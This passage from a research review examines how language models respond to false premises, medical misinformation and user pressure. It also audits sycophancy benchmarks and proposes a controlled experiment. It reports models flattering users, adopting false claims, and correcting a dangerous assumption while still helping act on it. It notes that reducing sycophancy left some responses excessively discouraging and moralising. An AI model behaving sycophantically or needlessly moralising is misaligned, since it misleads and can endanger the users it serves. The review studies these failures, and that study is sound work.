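Training on random errors protected the model considerably against likely errors, but it lost about half its advantage in singling out the error. Most of that loss came from operator errors, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. The corrupted program was in the model's input during the repair, so this result applies more directly to context than the experiments with training labels do.

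These were still isolated errors in programs that otherwise worked. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models programs that the models had written and that had failed their tests. Those programs typically differed from a correct solution in 59 places, and neither kind of training let the models repair more than a few of them.

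## Evidence from real users and deployed systems

In most experiments so far, researchers invented the errors or chose where to put them. Studies of real use start from mistakes people have made, so they can show how common those mistakes are and how models respond to them, but they rarely include random errors for comparison.

### How often questions rest on a false assumption

People often ask questions that assume something false without stating it. For example, "Why is metformin banned in the US?" assumes a ban on a diabetes drug that American doctors prescribe widely. Minerva-7B corrected far fewer falsehoods when the prompt assumed them, so models may be especially likely to miss mistakes in this form.

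Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, examined 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that about 13% rested on a false assumption. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. In two earlier collections of natural questions, the shares were 21% and 25%.

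Medical questions show a similar range. Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *What Patients Really Ask*, collected 4,012 questions that Google suggests to people who search for the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States. GPT-5 classified 16.1% as containing a false assumption and another 7.5% as implying a dangerous intention, such as taking a dog's medicine. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, looked at 33,090 questions that doctors had answered on a Reddit forum and kept 1,103 (3.3%) in which the doctor corrected the patient's premise instead of answering the question as asked. The 3.3% is a minimum, because they discarded unclear cases and a doctor may let a minor mistake pass.

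These rates matter for judging defences. Wang and colleagues found that methods that caught more false assumptions generally also rejected more true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions about cancer without any documents, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Suppose 1,000 questions each rest on one assumption, and 13% of the assumptions are false. The model would correctly reject about 120 false assumptions and wrongly reject more than 580 true ones. A test containing only false assumptions would give it a score of 93% and leave out those wrong rejections. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% rate, simply answering the question beat every method designed to catch false assumptions.

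### Whether people's mistakes agree

People frequently ask the questions that Google suggests, so a false assumption in one of them is probably widespread. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also collected 994 cancer myths from public websites for *Cancer-Myth*. Neither collection records how many people hold each belief.

Xiong and colleagues measured most directly whether mistakes cluster. Clicking on one of Google's suggested questions brings up related ones, and the researchers followed random sequences of up to ten clicks. A question contained a false assumption 23.5% of the time when the previous one did, and 14.9% of the time when it did not. If the overall rate stays constant along the sequence, the difference between these figures is the correlation between neighbouring questions, about 0.09. The correlation rises to 0.12 when dangerous intentions are counted as well. If a correlation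 of 0.09 held between every pair of questions, eight questions would give about as much information as five independent ones, but the correlation is probably weaker between questions further apart.

Xiong and colleagues interpret this as misinformation spreading from one question to the next, but some drugs may attract more myths than others, which would produce the same pattern. Google's software also determined which questions came next, so the sequences may not resemble one patient's train of thought.

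The correlation also measures only whether false assumptions tend to occur near one another, not whether they agree. Two questions containing unrelated myths about metformin count the same as two questions that both assume the imaginary ban. To measure agreement, researchers would need to record which wrong belief each question contains and how many different people hold it.

### Correcting an assumption and still acting on it

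Xiong and colleagues gave ten models 359 questions that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had both classed as containing a false assumption. They checked GPT-5's judgments against human ones, then used it to judge whether each answer dealt with the assumption. GPT-5 succeeded on 91% of the questions, GPT-4o on 86%, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 84% and Llama-3.1-70B on 51%. GPT-5's score may be somewhat too high, since it helped select the questions and graded its own answers.

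On Cancer-Myth, by contrast, GPT-4o fully corrected only 5.8% of false assumptions, and the best model tested, Gemini-1.5-Pro, corrected 27.2%. The myths had circulated among real people, but models wrote the questions. Zhu and colleagues then kept only questions that one of three models, including GPT-4o, had answered badly. Doctors reviewed 888 of these and approved 585. As with the model-written hard negatives in NoisyBench, the scores are low partly because Zhu and colleagues looked for difficult cases. The questions were also more detailed than Google's, and only full corrections counted.

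A model can correct a false assumption and then answer as if it were true. Sambara and colleagues describe a diabetic patient with a red, injured toe who asks how to remove a splinter. The patient needs urgent medical attention, yet GPT-5 warned against removing the splinter and then explained how to do it. The researchers tested five models on 100 of their Reddit questions. Doctors defined what counted as going along with the patient's mistake. GPT-5 judged the answers by those definitions and agreed with doctors 93% of the time.

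| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still went along with the mistake | Went along with it when told the false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

GPT-5 must have both corrected a false assumption and gone along with one on at least 61 of the 100 questions, because the two figures, 88 and 73, add up to 161. A test that recorded only corrections would have counted those answers as successes. Telling the models which assumptions were false helped, but even Opus 4.5 went along with a third of them.

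The right answer is not always clear. Xiong and colleagues counted it as an error when GPT-5 said that healthy adults could generally take two 400 mg ibuprofen tablets at once for short-term pain. That exceeds the usual over-the-counter dose, but doctors prescribe single doses of 800 mg. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors whose answers they used as a standard may sometimes have been wrong.

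Neither study compares natural misconceptions with arbitrary ones. A researcher could do so by replacing the ban on metformin with a false assumption that nobody holds, such as that pharmacies sell it only on Tuesdays, and keeping the rest of the question the same. Without that control, the results show how often models fail on real mistakes, but not whether they fail because the mistakes are widely believed.

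### False claims in hospital notes and on Reddit

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how Mahmud Omar and colleagues placed false medical claims in three kinds of text. They took real hospital discharge notes and added one invented recommendation to each, collected health myths from Reddit, and used 300 short cases written by doctors. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the study, published in February 2026, covered 20 models.

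Overall, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims. Medical Brief reports that GPT-4o accepted about 10% and the weakest models more than 60%. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* reports that the models accepted 46% of the false claims in hospital notes and 9% of those in Reddit-style text.

The models accepted the invented recommendations in the notes more often than the existing myths in the Reddit posts, although the myths were the more natural errors. Live Science presents this as the effect of putting the same claim into clinical language, but the claims differed as well as the style and apparent source. One possible reason for the result is that well-known myths attract corrections, which also appear in training data, while a new falsehood that sounds professional may have no published correction. If so, a test built from famous misconceptions could underestimate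 the danger of less familiar ones.

Omar and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison by changing the wording around a claim to include fallacious arguments, such as appeals to popularity or authority. Most of these arguments made models less likely to accept the claim, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, but appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to. Models may have learned to recognise some bad arguments while still giving too much weight to a doctor's credentials.

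### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented failure in a deployed system involved an update to GPT-4o that had looked good in tests. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

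Before release, OpenAI had run four main kinds of check:

- Standard tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality.
- Expert staff talked to the model to see how it behaved.
- Safety tests looked mainly for help with malicious requests, and also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

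The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some experts said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes, which had each seemed beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. This fits the explanation that sycophancy comes from human approval. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of sycophancy before and after, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

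A larger A/B test would probably not have caught GPT‑4o's sycophancy. If many users prefer agreement, their ratings err in the same direction, and adding more users does not correct the error. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Their combined ratings could be very precise and still be a poor measure of whether the answers were sound.

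### Do users prefer sycophantic answers?

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) tested whether users' ratings reflect a model's reliability. The study used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, the soft version to be supportive and criticise gently, and the hard version to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The baseline had no such instructions.

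In initial standard tests, all four versions scored 53% to 54% on general-knowledge questions when no user pressured them. The versions differed greatly when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one version. The table compares their ratings with those for the objective version, on a five-point scale and after statistical adjustment.

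| Version | Accuracy on TruthfulQA after challenges | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Reference | Reference |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.78 higher | 0.64 higher |
| Soft | 44.7% | 0.71 higher | 0.47 higher |
| Hard | 8.7% | 0.81 higher | 0.52 higher |

People rated the most accurate version lowest and trusted it 0.52 points less than the baseline. Their ratings of the baseline and the hard version did not differ significantly, although the hard version was 51 points less accurate under pressure. A company that relied on ratings like these could miss a severe loss of reliability.

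The policy questions had no agreed right answer and the accuracy test took place separately, so the participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

In a second experiment, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Another model graded the quality of the final emails, and the grades did not differ significantly between versions. One task was to complain about the wrong headphones, where sycophancy may do little harm. Agreement is riskier for someone asking about a dangerous diet.

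### What developers measured in 2026

Developers now test for some of these failures before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, treats false premises separately from other factual errors. Mythos Preview rejected 80% of false premises and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 77.2%, according to soundtech2's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Such figures depend heavily on the choice of premises. GPT-4o, for example, scored 86% on Google's questions but 5.8% on Cancer-Myth. The figures also don't measure how often a model wrongly rejects a true premise.

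Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also studied natural conversations. It sampled a million from March and April 2026 and identified 37,657 in which people asked for guidance. An automatic classifier checked these for signs of sycophancy, such as undeserved praise and unwillingness to disagree. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Questions about relationships and spirituality often have no accepted answer, so the classifier measured Claude's manner more than its accuracy.

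Anthropic then gave newer models real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, and graded how the newer models continued them. It found half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance from Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. This is a realistic test of misleading context because the errors occurred naturally and include the earlier model's own replies. But because the conversations were chosen for older models' failures, the test may favour a newer model with different weaknesses.

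OpenAI's tests for disallowed content similarly include a set of conversations based on difficult examples from real use. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* warns that the error rates on these conversations do not represent ordinary use. Examples from real use can therefore be as unrepresentative as invented ones if developers select them for difficulty.

Reducing sycophancy can also have a downside. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

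## Audits of the tests

A model's accuracy can stay level while many of its individual answers change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. The words were built from random letters, so they support no answer. The table gives results for five of their eight models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

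| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Average change per question | Loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Let Δ<sub>i</sub> be the change in a model's chance of answering question i correctly. The change in accuracy is the mean of Δ<sub>i</sub>, so gains and losses offset each other. The average size of the change per question is the mean of |Δ<sub>i</sub>|, so gains and losses both increase it.

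Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without misleading context. If the context turns 40 right answers wrong and 35 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points, although 75 answers have changed.

This offsetting happens across questions, in the overall score, and can hide many changed answers. If errors instead cancel within a prompt, the answer to that question stays the same, so few answers should change. Min and colleagues' average loss of 2.6 points with random labels is compatible with either explanation, so it is weak evidence that models average out the errors in their context.

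Some answers would change even without added text, because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, one of two runs will be right and the other wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each question 20 times with added text and 20 times without. To estimate how much of the change was due to chance, they drew both sets of answers from the runs without added text. For gpt-4.1, the raw average change was 6.5 points and chance accounted for 2.2, leaving the 4.3 in the table.

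Chance has a larger effect on the worst-affected tenth of questions, because bad luck helps put questions in that group. For gpt-4.1, the raw loss in this group was 30.7 points, of which chance accounted for 11.0. When the researchers used half of the runs to pick the questions and the other half to measure the loss, the loss was 23.5 points.

The affected questions differed from model to model, and the correlation between models' changes averaged 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Amiraz and colleagues, however, found that models largely agreed on which passages were distracting. Noise may therefore affect each model differently, while a misleading passage affects many models at once. The comparison is loose, because Amiraz and colleagues ranked passages for the same question. Most of these tests ran without reasoning, and asking gpt-4.1 to reason step by step cut its average change from 4.3 points to 1.3.

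### Filler and correct cues

If meaningless text can change answers, a test of misleading text needs a control prompt with harmless text in the same place. Ravikiran and Vohra included one in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026). They gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, and added one sentence to each. The control sentence stated that the question came from an evaluation set. Other sentences stated that an expert or a majority had chosen a particular option. For each question, they picked one wrong option at random and used it in every misleading prompt.

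| Added sentence | Accuracy | Right answers that switched to the named wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | 49.9% | Not reported |
| A majority chose the wrong option | 44.6% | 12.5% |
| An expert chose the wrong option | 30.0% | 41.1% |
| A majority chose the right option | 73.8% | Does not apply |
| An expert chose the right option | 84.9% | Does not apply |

Accuracy with filler was about the same as with no added sentence (49.2%), so the extra sentence alone does not explain the fall to 30.0%. The last column covers only questions that a model answered correctly without a cue. GPT-5.4 gave the named wrong option on 21.4% of all questions, but on only 10.1% of those it had first answered correctly.

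Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often filler moved a right answer to the wrong option named in the misleading claim. Without that figure, we can't tell how much switching would occur with no misleading claim. Suppose filler turns 9% of right answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers right, so that accuracy stays level. With ten options and errors spread evenly, 1% of the right answers would move to the named option by chance. A switching rate of 41.1% is far above that, but Claude's rate of 1.3% when the cue came from another AI assistant could be entirely noise.

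The noise floor can be much higher. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) gave seven open models questions in six African languages and followed up each correct answer three times. The table shows how often a model chose one particular wrong option at least once.

| Follow-up | Chose the wrong option |
|---|---|
| Asks again without naming an option | 14.5% |
| Names the option but tells the model not to rely on it | 27.6% |
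| Reports the option as a previous answer and asks the model to verify | 38.6% |
| States that the option is correct | 67.8% |

A test with only the last follow-up would have attributed all 67.8% to the false claim. Many of the first answers were also fragile. Of 1,415 correct ones, only 611 were still correct and readable when the researchers reordered the options. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a close control for challenges of this kind, which is to replay the same conversation with only the line of pressure deleted.

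Including a correct cue keeps a test from rewarding a model that simply ignores its users, a risk that *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) also points out. In Ravikiran and Vohra's test, accuracy rose from 49.9% with filler to 84.9% with a correct expert, so the models corrected at least about 70% of the answers they had got wrong with filler. They changed only 41.1% of their right answers when the expert was wrong, so they followed the expert more readily when the expert was right. This may be only because they were less sure of the answers they had got wrong.

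Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions with correct and incorrect user opinions. Every model was most accurate with a correct opinion and least accurate with an incorrect one. Larger models gave up right answers less often, and in most model families they also accepted more corrections, so size may ease the trade-off between resisting false claims and accepting true ones. The researchers also counted how often a right answer turned wrong even though the user had endorsed it. Deference cannot explain those changes, so they are another sign of the noise.

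### Two confounds in SycEval

SycEval (Fanous et al., 2025) measures how models respond to objections of four strengths, from plain disagreement to a made-up citation. Its mathematics results suggested that models change their answers more often when the objection comes before they answer (61.75%) than when it comes after (56.52%).

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that the two weakest objections differed in more than timing. An objection made in advance has to name an alternative answer, while the later one only told the model it was wrong. The researchers added a later objection that names an answer and tested three small open models. The table shows changes, in percentage points, in how often the final answer matched the user's claim.

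| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting first, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The effect of timing reversed in three of the five comparisons. That fits Yao and colleagues' finding that "I think the answer is X" works better as a reply than alongside the question. Llama's free-form answers also support the explanation. Naming an answer added 49.5 points with the weakest objection but only about 4 to 6 points with the two strongest, which already named an answer in both versions.

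Part of the naming effect comes from the measure itself, since a model can match an unnamed answer only by coincidence. The share of right answers each model gave up avoids this problem. On multiple-choice questions, naming an alternative raised that share from 29.3% to 59.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-4B it went from 2.0% to 1.0%, so that model's whole increase in matching came from accepting corrections. SycEval's overall score would hide this difference because it counts both giving up a right answer and accepting a correction as sycophancy, as *FIGS* (2026) explains.

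The other confound is the position of the formatting instruction, such as a request to reply with a single letter. Gupta and colleagues moved it from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave up right answers 19.0 percentage points more often, and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. However, the instruction's wording differed slightly between the two positions, and the difference between the models was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. When they moved SycEval's own instruction word for word in free-form questions, the rate fell by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed for Qwen3-4B. The evidence for the naming confound is therefore much stronger.

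The experiment also shows why tests need filler text as a comparison. When the user gave a false argument, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 59.5% of its right answers. Adding a request for a concise reply raised this to 68.2%, but adding a sentence of the same length about having looked at the question again that evening raised it to 70.0%. The first increase therefore may not be due to the request's content.

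SycEval was still in use in November 2026, when Yang and colleagues applied its protocol to compare training stages. They gave every version of a model the same prompts, so differences in wording cannot directly explain differences between stages. A particular wording could still affect some versions more than others, as it did with Gupta and colleagues' models.

### Questions, assertions and wording

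The result also depends on whether the user asks or asserts something. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into matching assertions. Two other model calls scored the responses of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. Scores were 24 percentage points higher for assertions than for questions, and rose further when the user expressed more certainty.

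The topics were debatable, so these scores do not measure whether models adopt false claims. A question also gives a model less to agree with, which probably lowers a score that includes excessive agreement. Still, a test that compares a neutral question with a false assertion changes both the form of the sentence and its truth. A correct assertion worded the same way is a better comparison.

Wording can matter even when the form stays the same. In one test by Awuni and colleagues, paraphrasing a false claim in Twi, a Ghanaian language, reduced Qwen3-8B's adoption rate from 70.8% to 4.2%. The test covered only one model and 48 questions, but its result is a reason not to rely on a single phrasing.

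An instruction to check the answer also affects how often models adopt it. When Awuni and colleagues presented a wrong option as a "candidate answer", asking models to verify the question independently cut adoption from 54.1% to 26.8%. When they presented it as the "correct answer", the same request cut adoption only from 74.7% to 67.0%. Calling the option correct raised adoption by about 20 percentage points without the request and 40 with it.

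Sometimes the wording changes what the user is asking. The phrasing with the largest effect in Seo and colleagues' study was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered accuracy by 29 points when X was wrong. But a model that answers X may just be reporting what the user said "we" think.

### Scoring plausibility

A fair comparison between scattered and consistent errors also needs wrong answers that are equally plausible. For the capital of the United States, for example, New York is a more plausible wrong answer than Memphis. *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (Mozafari, Abdallah et al., 2025) introduces a suitable collection, PlausibleQA, which has 10,000 trivia questions with ten wrong answers each.

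Llama-3.3-70B wrote the wrong answers and rated each from 0 to 100. It then compared the answers to each question in pairs, three times per pair, and the researchers kept the majority verdict. One method they used to turn such verdicts into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength s and assumes that

P(a is judged more plausible than b) = s<sub>a</sub> / (s<sub>a</sub> + s<sub>b</sub>)

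An answer three times as strong as another should win 75% of the comparisons between the two. The final scores come from a related method that starts from the original ratings.

On 100 questions, the pairwise verdicts matched the majority of three human judges 79.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 87% on easy questions and 69% on hard ones. Models were also worse at rejecting higher-scoring wrong answers, as expected if the scores measure plausibility.

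A researcher can hold plausibility fixed by choosing wrong answers with nearly equal scores, or study its effect by choosing answers from different bands, such as below 33 and above 67, and keeping everything else the same. The scores are still one model's judgments, and Kawada and Kellis found that models are most easily misled by errors they are prone to make themselves, so it makes sense to check how often the model under test gives each wrong answer without any hint.

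PlausibleQA's own robustness test never includes a correct cue. It asks models whether each wrong answer is correct, so a model that always said "no" would get a perfect score. That might help explain why Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the five models, did best on one of the measures.

### A matched design

One experiment can combine these controls. Suppose the question is which country hosted the first men's football World Cup, and the wrong answers Brazil, Argentina and Italy have nearly equal plausibility scores. The correct answer is Uruguay. Each prompt contains five short notes from different sources. Two notes stay the same in every prompt and state true facts that name no country, such as that thirteen teams took part, while the other three vary.

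| Condition | The three notes that vary | Notes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean context | Brazil, Argentina and Italy have each won a World Cup | 0 of 5 |
| Scattered errors | One note each names Brazil, Argentina and Italy as the host | 3 of 5 |
| Repeated error | All three name Brazil as the host | 3 of 5 |
| Correct cue | All three name Uruguay as the host | 0 of 5 |

The last three conditions use the same three sentences in the same order and differ only in the country named. The repeated error has three versions, with Brazil, Argentina and Italy as the host, so each wrong answer appears equally often in the two corrupted conditions. The scattered version rotates the countries through the three positions. A second clean version mentions one country in all three notes, to match the repeated error.

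The researcher first asks each question without notes and checks that the model still answers correctly when the wording changes or, in a multiple-choice test, when the options are reordered. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* also uses this screen. The model then answers every prompt 20 times. For each question, the researcher records the shares of answers that name Uruguay, each of the three wrong countries, and anything else.

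Comparing the model's answers with the clean context to its answers without any notes would show the effect of adding text. The rate at which the model names Brazil, Argentina or Italy in the clean context is the noise floor, which includes the effect of mentioning those countries.

Comparing scattered errors with the clean context would show whether errors that contradict each other still mislead the model. If accuracy fell but the model mostly gave answers that no note supported, the notes would have confused it. If it named one of the three countries more often than in the clean context, it would have adopted some of the errors.

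Comparing repeated with scattered errors isolates the effect of agreement, since both prompts contain three wrong notes. Halawi and colleagues' permuted and random labels, by contrast, differed in error rate. Suppose the model names each of the three countries 5% of the time with scattered errors, or 15% in total, and names the repeated country 40% of the time. Whatever remained of the 25-point difference after subtracting each condition's noise floor would be the effect of agreement. Comparing 40% with 5% would be misleading, because the repeated country appears as the host in three notes instead of one. If each note had a separate chance of misleading the model, the two totals would be about equal.

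The correct cue is most useful on questions the model gets wrong without help, and this question probably isn't one of them. If three correct notes rarely changed the model's wrong answers, finding that it also rarely adopted repeated errors would show only that it ignored the notes. If the model followed correct notes much more often than false ones, even on questions where it had been equally unsure, it would be distinguishing between them.

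Results for each question would show whether a moderate average came from a small effect on every question or a complete reversal on a few. Twenty answers to a question give only a rough rate, with a margin of about 20 points either way when the true rate is 40%. A researcher looking for the worst questions should therefore use half of the answers to pick them and the other half to measure them.

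A lower adoption rate with scattered errors could have two causes. The errors might support different answers and cancel out, or the model might detect that the sources disagree and rely less on all of them. A further test could keep the three conflicting notes and add one that gives the correct answer, Uruguay, to a question the model gets wrong. If the model followed the correct note less often than when the other notes were harmless, it might be relying less on every note, but the wrong notes might also be reducing the correct note's effect by supporting other answers.
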